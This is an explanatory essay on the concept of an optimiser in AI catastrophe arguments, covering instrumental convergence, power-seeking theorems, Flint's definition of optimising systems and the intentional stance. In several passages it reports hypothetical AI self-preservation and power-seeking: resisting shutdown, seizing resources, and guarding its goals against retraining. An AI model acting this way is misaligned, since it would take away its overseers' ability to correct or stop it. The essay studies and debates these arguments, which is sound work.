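# Are Optimisers Real? The Concept of a Goal-Pursuing System in AI Risk Arguments

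## What AI risk arguments mean by an optimiser

An optimiser is a system that reliably brings about outcomes that rank high by some objective, across varied conditions. Its objective is the ranking or scoring of outcomes that people say it pursues, such as won games above lost ones or a warm room above a cold one. Since the 2000s, the idea has been central to arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Those arguments concern a powerful optimiser, which steers the world at large towards its objective and gets around obstacles, including people. Dovetail, a group working on the mathematics of agents, concedes in *Defining optimization* that researchers have no agreed formal definition of such a system. Researchers also dispute whether "optimiser" refers to one real kind of thing.

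### The argument in steps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Leaving aside the details on which they differ, it runs:

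1. Advanced AI systems will pursue objectives.
2. Those objectives may differ from ours.
3. Acquiring resources and resisting interference help with most objectives.
4. So a system that pursues its objective strongly enough is dangerous: it will take what people need and resist their attempts to stop it.

The main reason to expect AI to pursue objectives is competence. A system that carries out a long project in an unpredictable world will meet obstacles, and to finish it must notice them, find another way and keep going. MIRI concludes in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Soares, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, treats an AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of want-like behaviour as "more-or-less the same fact", and expects both to fade together. In the online *Resources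 for Chapter 3* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they say an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it did, whether or not it has feelings.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so an optimiser's objective could differ from ours. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could excel at all three and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only goal. The thesis doesn't establish how likely such a mismatch is. To judge that, MIRI looks at how developers make AI. Training shapes outward behaviour, and it may leave a system pursuing something that was merely correlated with success in training, much as natural selection for reproduction left humans with a taste for sugar.

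Bostrom calls the claim about resources and interference the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some intermediate goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot. It can't play chess when it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Money would buy it chess books and tutors, so its harmless-looking goal also gives it a motive to rob banks, as he wrote in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even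 though filing one serves most of the things people want. He also allows that an agent that can't expand easily, or that has rivals of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by gathering resources.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the thesis conflates claims of very different strength. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he grants that power would help with many goals. The claim that many agents will pursue power is stronger, and the claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

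Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove versions of the thesis, but Thorstad argues that their theorems fall short of the strong claim. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled a universe divided into regions and found that an agent will drain resources from a region if it is indifferent to that region's state and can use the resources better elsewhere. This doesn't show whether a real AI would be indifferent to the region with people in it. Alexander Turner and colleagues derived a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which is much weaker than a tendency to seize power. Thorstad adds that the theorems omit designers' choices and moral motivation. He also objects that they assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and that some of the threats described have easy technical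 fixes. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow's result supports convergence only on preserving options, preserving one's current aims and leaving less to chance.

Instrumental convergence gives a capable agent some reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. The argument for catastrophe also requires that nothing else outweigh that reason for the agent.

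### Utility and expected utility

The usual candidate for such an agent is the expected utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The maximiser always takes the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a delivery robot's utility function assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives today, 6 to one that arrives tomorrow and 0 to a lost parcel. The van is certain to deliver tomorrow, so sending it has an expected utility of 6. The drone has a 70 per cent chance of delivering today and a 30 per cent chance of losing the parcel. Sending the drone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot sends the drone.

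The choice between the drone and the van depends on the ratios of the differences between the numbers, so the order of the outcomes isn't enough to settle it. If the middle number were 8 instead of 6, the order would stay the same, but the van would win, 8 to 7. Doubling all the original numbers and adding 100 wouldn't change the result. The drone would still win, 114 to 112, because the gap between today and tomorrow would still be two thirds of the gap between tomorrow and never.

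Bostrom uses a maximiser to show how a modest goal could lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them, then keeps recounting them in case it has made an error. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of its count. A recount that makes it 99.99 per cent sure raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999, so the agent recounts, and it can use any resource that allows another check. But if the recount itself reduces utility by 0.001, the agent stops, because 0.9989 is less than 0.999. Bostrom himself says that the testing continues only if it has no relevant downside and the agent has nothing better to do. A machine that made 32 paperclips by a fixed routine would stop whether or not recounting had a downside.

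### Four senses of the word

Few systems that people call optimisers are expected utility maximisers. The word has at least three other uses in this literature.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve "optimiser" for systems that search through a set of candidates, such as plans or actions, for those that score well by a criterion the system represents internally. They are concerned with learned optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to satisfy an objective. Evan Hubinger justified the definition on the podcast AXRP (2021) by saying that once a model searches, the criterion it selects by has become "an objective of sorts". Other writers mean a process that pushes the world towards certain states, whatever goes on inside it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, recommends thinking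 of a process as optimising when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its internal state and exact actions. Whether a process passes this test depends partly on who is predicting it.

Four familiar systems sort differently under each sense.

| | Searches candidates | Pushes the world towards certain states | Maximises expected utility | Best predicted by a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
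| Thermostat | No | Yes, one building's temperature | No | Hardly |
| Chess engine | Yes | Only the game | Roughly, within the game | Yes, within the game |
| Natural selection | Yes, by trial in the world | Yes | No | Partly |
| Language-model agent | Disputed | Yes, when it completes tasks | Nobody has shown it | Often; how widely is disputed |

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a simple thermostat in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the book's online material. In such a thermostat, a strip of two metals bends with the temperature and trips a switch. Theirs holds a house between 70 and 74°F in most weather without predicting or comparing anything. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater for ever. Someone who knew about the strip would predict this correctly, but would get it wrong by assuming that the thermostat had the goal of a comfortable house.

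A chess engine examines a great many moves. For anyone playing IBM's Deep Blue, it was far easier to predict that the program would win than to predict which moves it would make. But a chess engine does nothing if someone tips over the board. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), an essay from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues against Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside its search space, which contains no off-switches or banks. Omohundro's robot has to be a different kind of machine, one with a model of the room and of itself in it.

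Natural selection has no model of anything and tests candidates as living organisms. It is also not a utility maximiser, because one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and no utility function can rank them that way. Rohin Shah points out in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) that we can predict how fast change will happen from the mathematics of evolution, but not from "it maximises reproduction".

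The language-model agent is the most important case, and it is hard to classify. It is a network trained on text and run in a loop with tools that let it edit files or send messages. It may write out several plans and compare them, which is a form of search, but we can't infer from this whether the network also searches internally. We can predict much of what the agent does from the task it has been given, though how well this works in unfamiliar situations is an empirical question.

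Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, warns in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) against assuming that a system that searches for solutions also steers its environment. Linear programming software, which finds the best values of some quantities under fixed constraints, searches very well but doesn't steer anything. A simple reinforcement learner that looks up the best-rated action in a table steers its environment without any internal search. Skalse finds the mistaken assumption in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where software looking for a solution comes up with a plan to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who might interrupt it. One commenter suggested a way that a program that only searches could come to steer, which is that training can alter it from outside. If so, the danger depends on how developers train the program, and more search power alone does not produce it.

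Shah's own test distinguishes between systems that behave identically in familiar circumstances. One noughts-and-crosses player works out the best move from the rules, while another looks up its moves in a giant table. Both play the same perfect game. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first still plays perfectly but the second loses to almost anyone. Shah suggests that when we say a system has a goal, we are predicting what it will do in circumstances it has not met, such as a person reaching for the off-switch.

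### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes a related distinction between selection and control. His example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and scores each result. It can try any candidate, and only the final output counts. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies one path and can't go back to try another. Each adjustment changes which adjustments remain open, and the full result is available only when there is nothing left to adjust.

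This affects what we can say about how strongly a system optimises. We can compare annealing's output with a random pick because the candidates and their scores are given. To assess the missile, we have to decide what would have happened otherwise, and perhaps also guess its target.

A chess engine combines control and selection. It is a controller in the actual game, where every move affects the outcome, and it uses selection to choose its moves. Demski notes that this is the best known way to build a powerful controller, and that the search should be judged by whether it finds good moves according to the engine's model, but the controller by whether it wins. Control doesn't require search, however. Plants achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent target represented anywhere. Hubinger's definition excludes them, and would exclude an AI built on similar lines.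 Demski thinks such an AI could still be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan a betrayal. He tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, found exceptions, and ended "still somewhat confused". The two concepts are probably best treated as two ways of analysing a system, with some systems needing both.

### What the argument needs

None of these senses is enough to make a system dangerous. The risk argument requires a system whose objective concerns outcomes in the world, which rules out the linear-programming software. The system must also be capable in many domains, since a plan to take control would involve computing, money and human psychology. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, can only play chess. The system must persistently pursue some long-term result, and it must overcome obstacles, including people. In MIRI's example, an AI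 moving a ball up a hill treats a person in its path just as it treats a wall.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect these properties to develop together, because even a little planning is useful. A driver who has learned the street map, rather than memorised the turns between two places, can plot a new route when the destination changes. They think natural selection gradually favoured minds that can plan like this, and that training will too.

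Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that the pressures towards goal-directed AI all favour the same kind of system. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives three reasons for expecting such AI: it is economically useful, training may produce it unintentionally, and arguments about rationality suggest that agents will make themselves more consistent. The property that makes most goals deadly is something close to utility maximisation, and it is unclear whether any of these pressures would produce it. Grace imagines a robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably while never looking for new ways to get houses tidied. She calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents and suspects that buyers would often prefer them, just as employers tend to prefer staff who keep to their role over staff who advance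 the company by unforeseen means.

The pressure towards consistency may not lead to maximisation either. In a simpler version of Grace's example, a system prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices the conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, it still prefers apples to oranges and pears to apples, so it is no more consistent than before.

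Part of the future Grace sketched is out of date. She imagined customers mostly wanting tools that turn inputs into outputs, but MIRI reports that the leading companies are now explicitly trying to build goal-oriented systems. Her question about *which* goal-directedness they are building is still a good one. An agent that works round a broken piece of software to finish a job shows the tenacity MIRI describes, but this doesn't establish whether it would also work round a person who cancels the job.

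There are three main views of optimisers. The first is that they are a kind of physical system. Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbance. The second is that goals are an observer's description. This leaves open whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences, and Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) challenges Yudkowsky and Soares on this point. The third is that capable AI need not be an optimiser. AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* says we expect it to be one because every intelligence we knew before AI was a product of evolution. People who hold these views disagree on six questions. Can anyone measure the amount of optimisation? Does competence force a system to maximise expected utility, as "coherence arguments" are meant to show?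 Do physics and computation allow a general optimiser? Do trained neural networks search for ways to reach a goal? Are the errors of AI models consistent or random? Do AI agents keep the same objective across situations?

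## The view that optimisers are a physical kind of system

Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way your friend will go at any junction, but you can be confident that the car will reach the airport. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, points out that this is odd. We usually predict the future by working forwards from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. Here we can predict the end of the journey without predicting any of the steps or knowing where in the city it began.

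On the view that optimisers are a physical kind of system, the prediction that the friend will reach the airport works because the friend would still have got there, by different turns, after setting out from another house or meeting a closed road. This is a fact about the friend and the city that would be true even if nobody were making predictions, and one could test it by closing a road.

One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict how the ball in a pinball machine will bounce, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that gravity never lets water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A driver, however, will start by heading away from the airport if that is the quickest route there. The ball and the driver both have a predictable destination, but the driver can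 get past far more obstacles.

### Flint's definition

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, puts the ball and the driver in one family and treats the difference between them as a matter of degree. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of possible arrangements of its parts, the target configuration set, from a larger set of arrangements, the basin of attraction. The system must also keep tending towards the same target if disturbed on the way.

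Flint's example is a crew of builders sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint. The chamber as a whole tends towards arrangements that contain the finished house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew replaces them the next day. If someone scrambles the chamber so thoroughly that no builders survive, the house never gets built, because the system has left its basin. Flint likewise describes existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin.

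A reviewer of the essay on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, noted that the requirement about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't change where it is heading. Without that requirement, the definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor, and Flint acknowledges the connection. The requirement is still useful in practice, because we can push a system and see what it does, but we can't inspect its whole basin.

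Flint describes optimising systems along three dimensions. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory. Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a growing tree does not. Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving its competence intact. Changing a few memory cells would make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different part of its valley.

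### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's first worked example is a short program that finds the square root of two by a method called gradient descent. It searches for the lowest point of the curve (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2. The program starts with an estimate and computes the slope of the curve there, 4x(x² − 2). It then subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the estimate and repeats both steps until the slope is almost zero.

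If the first estimate is 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. After about 1,300 steps the program stops at 1.41421356. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the slope becomes 3,920 and the next step lowers the estimate by 3.92, to 6.08. The estimate keeps falling, to 5.23 and then 4.70, and the program finishes with the same answer to eight decimal places. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable halfway through.

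Flint writes that the initial estimate can be "any number whatsoever". The arithmetic shows otherwise.

| Starting estimate | Next two estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008 | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23 | √2 |
| 0 | None | Stops at once and returns 0 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | −√2 |
| 20 | −11.84, −5.30 | −√2 |
| 50 | −449.6, about 363,000 | Grows until the computer can't store it |

The program stops at 0 because the curve is flat there, at the top of a hump between the two low points. From −1 it descends to the other low point. From 50 it fails because each step multiplies the estimate by 1.008 − 0.004x², and this factor is below −1 once x is more than about 22.4 from zero. Every step then overshoots and lands further out on the opposite side. From starting points between about 15.9 and 22.4, the program overshoots at first and then settles, but it can settle on either root, with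 20 leading to −√2 and 22 to √2.

The basin depends on which target we specify. A start at −1 is outside the basin if the target is √2 alone, but inside it if the target is both roots. None of this refutes the definition, since Flint says elsewhere in the essay that every basin has a finite extent.

### Balls, trees and satellites

A ball in a valley is among the simplest of Flint's optimising systems. The ball rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, and a push only delays it. The system is robust to changes in the ball's position and speed but to little else. For example, the ball would no longer roll to the bottom if someone reshaped it into a cube.

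Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Systems can range continuously from the ball alone to the ball with a very capable robot, so Flint sees no sharp line between optimising and not optimising. The robot also adds new weaknesses. One altered bit in its memory might disable it, and a reversed sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley and defend it there just as competently.

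Flint's tree grows in a sealed region 100 metres across. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in that region is a uniform haze, so the arrangements that contain a full-grown tree are a tiny target. The tree grows towards that target whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and even after losing a branch. If someone cuts it down at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimising. Even the DNA doesn't, because every cell has its own copy and damage to a few copies would hardly affect the tree. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth.

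Billiard balls and satellites are his examples of systems that don't optimise. If you move one billiard ball while the others are rolling, they all come to rest in a different arrangement. If you push a satellite, it stays in its new orbit and has no tendency to go back. (Flint later gives an orbiting satellite as an example of a system that settles into a repeating loop. That contradicts his earlier verdict, which is the right one for an orbit without air resistance.)

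Both verdicts depend on the choice of target. If the target is for all the billiard balls to be at rest, friction brings them there from any start, however often someone nudges them. The states in which nothing moves are also a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of position and speed. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that a billiard table optimises for stillness. A commenter made a similar point about satellites in low orbit. Thin air slows them, so wreckage on the ground is a target that they reach from many different orbits.

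### Bottle caps and livers

Flint's focus on whole systems was partly a response to two counterexamples. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, criticised definitions on which a system optimises an objective if the objective is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap passes that test because it keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

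Filan allows that we could exclude the cap because "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser". His liver is harder to exclude because it is complicated, even though it seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance. Without it he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else the liver could do to make him much richer.

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle is not an optimising system. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And if someone moves a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. In the liver case, he rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. A person who wants money forms an optimising system together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. Asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like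 asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint proposes to drop the idea of an optimiser as a separable part and ask only whether a whole system is an optimising system.

Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison with an absent system can also go wrong by excluding real optimisers. The name comes from philosophical examples in which a person is responsible for an act even though they could not have done otherwise. In one such case for optimisers, a building has two heating controllers, and the second switches on only if the first fails. Removing the first would not change the temperature, even though the first is the one controlling it. Flint's definition handles this case because it requires only that the building as a whole return to its temperature.

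However, the whole-system approach doesn't give Filan the kind of definition he wanted, one based on a system's internal workings that would let people tell whether a program optimises without running it. He worried that someone might train and deploy a controller without realising that it was itself optimising. Flint's test involves disturbing a system and observing the result, which could be a bad way to learn about a dangerous one. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition of the kind he wanted.

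The risk argument must also refer to the AI as a separate thing that people can copy, inspect or switch off. One commenter showed how to do this within Flint's scheme. A program solves a task if adding it to the task's surroundings turns the whole into an optimising system for that task's target. The program's general intelligence then depends on how many different tasks it can solve, and how quickly and robustly. Flint's idea of duality also allows for a separate AI, since some systems divide fairly cleanly into an engine and the thing it acts on. A program that runs equally well in a different data centre is a good candidate.

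### Which optimising systems are dangerous

A category that includes trees and rolling balls seems too broad to be much use in an argument about catastrophe. Flint's reviewer objected forcefully that optimisation in Flint's sense covers pandemics and runaway global warming as well as AI, and that these dangers need very different solutions. The reviewer thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it will be in.

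Flint treats optimising systems as a broader class than goal-directed agents but a narrower one than the AI services described by the researcher Eric Drexler. The reviewer replied that Flint gives a tree as his example of an optimising system that isn't an agent, but names no AI system of this kind.

A physical criterion can narrow the category. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) interprets a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a continuing flow of energy to stay there. A ball at the bottom of a valley needs no energy to stay put, so it has no goal in this sense, but a living tree still qualifies.

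Retargetability and breadth of robustness are more useful for identifying the systems that worry people, but neither is enough alone. Changing the 2 in Flint's program to a 3 makes it find the square root of three, and turning a thermostat's dial changes its target temperature. Both systems are easy to retarget, but they are harmless because each can correct only one quantity. A tree can recover from many kinds of damage, but even a slight change to its target, such as a different leaf shape, would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

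A system with both properties fits the risk argument much better. It would stay competent if its target changed, so it could serve a bad objective as well as a good one. It could also get past many kinds of obstacle, perhaps including people's attempts to stop it. An AI agent that takes typed instructions is highly retargetable, since a new sentence gives it a new task. Only experiments can show how broadly robust it is.

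This still doesn't give a sharp boundary, because both properties come in degrees. Retargetability might also fall as a system becomes more capable. An AI that tried to keep its present goals, as Bostrom expects many agents to do, would protect the part that stores its objective, so people would find it hardest to retarget when they most needed to. A single score for retargetability would miss that such a system was easy to give the wrong goal at first but became hard to correct later.

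### Who chooses the target?

The billiard table shows that an observer can change whether a system counts as an optimiser by choosing a different target. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that, in nearly all cases, whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary reference point. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. The relative size of the target is also adjustable. A commenter on Flint's essay imagined a program that keeps setting a variable to zero. Giving the variable more digits can make the basin as large as you like while the target stays the same size, without making the program any more capable.

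The best reply for the physical view is that once we choose a target, whether a system optimises for it is a physical fact. Similarly, a car's speed depends on whether we measure it from the roadside or from another car, but once we have chosen, the speed is not up to us. Some systems also don't count as optimisers whatever target we choose. For example, the different possible orbits of an ideal satellite with no air resistance never converge, so no small set of states will attract it from a larger one.

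Recent work on artificial life shows how experimenters can limit their own freedom to choose a system's target. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studies Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell's value changes according to the values around it. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold their shape as they travel across the grid. To decide what counted as the same creature, the team took 5,400 snapshots of each one moving undisturbed and worked out a typical profile of its active cells. The target was any state at least as close to that profile as the most unusual snapshot was.

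They then disturbed the creatures by adding regions from which no information could reach them. They ran four creatures in ten environments, starting each in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blocked regions, although nobody had designed a mechanism for this. The fourth died when it met them. In a second experiment, the team blocked a small patch at each point of a creature's body. The creature changed direction by a large amount only when it took a long time to recover and became badly distorted while recovering.

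Cool and colleagues interpret the creatures as giving up their direction of travel to preserve what appears to be a more fundamental goal, their shape. A sceptic can object that the team chose to measure shape, though they based the measure on undisturbed behaviour, and a creature could fail the test, as one did. The experimenters also chose the disturbances. A creature that survives missing information may not survive something else, so calling it "robust" means little unless we say which disturbances it is robust to.

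### Climbing an ordering

Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, replaces the target set with an ordering of states. A system optimises when its state moves up the ordering over time. The ordering must cover every pair of states, though it can rank two states equally, and if A ranks below B and B below C, then A must rank below C. It doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. For example, on an imaginary planet, probes roll to the bottoms of craters that are hidden by fog, and in the natural ordering, a position ranks higher the lower its elevation.

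An ordering has an advantage when a goal has no finishing point. Flint notes that the person in his example who wants money has no final bank balance to settle on, but an ordering can rank more money above less. An ordering can also be very coarse. In Altair's second example, a rocket carries samples back to Earth. All states with the samples safely on Earth rank high, and nearly all others rank equally low, so a state with the samples still on the launch pad ranks no higher than one in which the rocket has exploded.

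Altair deliberately separates optimisation from agency. Optimisation is broader and includes rolling balls, while he expects the really dangerous AIs to be agents. His answer to the objection about trees is therefore that the definition was never supposed to identify danger by itself. The freedom to choose an ordering is a bigger difficulty. He admits that someone could define the ordering as whatever path a system happened to follow and conclude that the system is a strong optimiser. He considers this problem solved and refers readers to another of his drafts.

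When outcomes are random, their order may not be enough to settle which agent does better, even if everyone agrees on it. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares two agents. One has an equal chance of reaching the best state or the third best. The other reaches the second best state 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. As with the delivery robot's choice between the van and the drone, we can't compare them without numbers for how good each state is, and adding those numbers begins to turn the account into one about maximising value.

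Another problem is when to judge the state. We could judge it at one fixed moment, but someone has to choose that moment. We could require every state to rank at least as high as the one before, but that would exclude a system that accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later. If we rank states by distance to the airport, for example, it would exclude the driver heading away from the airport.

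Dovetail acknowledges these limits. Its page *Order-theoretic optimization* uses one ordering for states and another for time, and Dovetail hopes to prove theorems general enough to apply to particular AI systems. The two orderings alone can show whether a system is moving up the ordering of states, but usually not whether it is optimising more strongly than another system. That comparison requires something more, such as probabilities or a utility function. Yudkowsky's measure in bits uses probabilities.

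### The search for a formal definition in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to ground the idea more firmly in physics. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) starts from a problem for any account in which many states lead to a few. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never become the same exact state. Only part of the system can converge, and the rest has to absorb the differences. When balls released at different heights all come to rest at the bottom of a valley, for example, the differences remain in the heat they gave off. Flint's definition still works if it applies only to some features of a system, such as the position of the ball. Flint also suggests assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit, since every real system eventually runs down.

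Daniel C lists three ways for an agent to meet this requirement. It can release heat into its surroundings, as a building crew does. It can record the differences in its own memory. Or it can use information it already has about the thing it wants to change. The standard illustration of the second is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that gathers all the molecules of a gas on one side of a room by opening and closing a door. Afterwards, the gas alone no longer shows which side each molecule came from, so the demon's memory must hold that information.

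The amount of blank memory the demon has left limits how much more sorting it can do. Physicists usually measure this kind of capacity with a form of entropy that depends on someone's probabilities. Daniel C instead uses the length of the shortest program that would print a description of the memory's state. This length depends on the state rather than on an observer's beliefs, although someone still has to choose a programming language and how finely to describe the state. The choice of language is supposed to matter little. This measure supports the claim that the capacity to optimise is physical, but it doesn't identify the objective, because the same blank memory would let the demon gather the molecules on either side of the room.

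Other work sets a stricter standard than convergence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a system may correct for disturbances and return to its attractor without any internal organisation that anticipates the future. It also distinguishes goals that a designer gives a machine from goals that a living system generates by keeping itself going. By this standard, many AI systems would lack goals of their own. This standard may be right for a theory of life, but it would not exclude the systems in the risk argument, because a robot that carries a ball over every barrier will do so whether the goal came from its own organisation or from its designer.

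## The view that goals are a way of describing a system

On the second view, a system has a goal if assuming that it has one is a good way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) set out this idea in *True Believers* by comparing three methods of prediction. The physical stance uses a thing's materials and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. It lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, we need the physical stance again. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, and then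 predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance works well for predicting a chess program's moves. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are any good, and an opponent who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore the rest. Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether the program *really* wants to win. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, because having them consists in nothing more.

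### Goals that do no work

Dennett noticed that his own lectern seemed to qualify as having beliefs and desires. We could predict its behaviour perfectly by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes it because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that any system, not just the lectern, can be described as pursuing a goal. They define a goal as an event. A system counts as pursuing it if the system's behaviour gives the event the best possible chance of happening at least once in the surroundings the system supposedly takes itself to be in. Every system meets this definition for some choice of goal and surroundings. One trivial choice is an event that will happen whatever the system does, since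 all behaviour is then equally good. (The similar claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function is central to the dispute over coherence arguments.) So we learn nothing about a system from being able to ascribe a goal to it, and we need a test for when doing so is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes that ascribing a goal to a system is worthwhile if it shortens the message needed to tell someone what the system did. The message must include the goal and how good the system is at achieving it.

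If the friend driving to the airport passes 100 junctions with two exits each, listing the turns takes 100 bits, or yes-or-no answers. Someone with the same map needs only the destination and a list of the turns where the driver strayed from the best route. The destination takes 10 bits if there are 1,024 places to choose from. If the driver made two mistakes, giving their number takes 7 bits and locating each one takes 7 more, so the whole message is 31 bits long. If 30 coin flips produce a jumble of heads and tails, you could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, but stating what it wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips.

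A coin that always lands heads fails for another reason. "It wants to land heads" shortens the message, but "it always lands heads" shortens it just as well. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that no description without goals be better.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by the goal it pursues. They give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start, then adjust the odds according to how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour. If that behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent descriptions taken together and 1 in 9,000 under the device descriptions, the odds are nine to one in favour of an agent. In tests with a triangle moving around a grid of walls and coloured balloons, a goal described some paths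 better, while a rule for reacting to whatever lay ahead described others better.

A falling stone is a device on this test, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if the room is cold, heat it" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of that network is mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The intentional stance therefore suits the network well, although Hubinger's definition wouldn't count it as an optimiser unless it turned out to search internally.

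These verdicts depend partly on how the method penalises descriptions. Orseau and colleagues considered penalising device descriptions that take a long time to compute, but realised that everything might then look like an agent, because their method does not penalise agents for the computation they use in planning. They suggest doubling the penalty for a long description of a goal to compensate, which may be sensible but is a choice someone has to make.

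### Would a cleverer observer see any goals?

Yudkowsky concedes that his test is "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one", meaning that it depends on what the observer knows. A powerful enough mind could model a human brain as a set of moving parts without needing to mention human goals.

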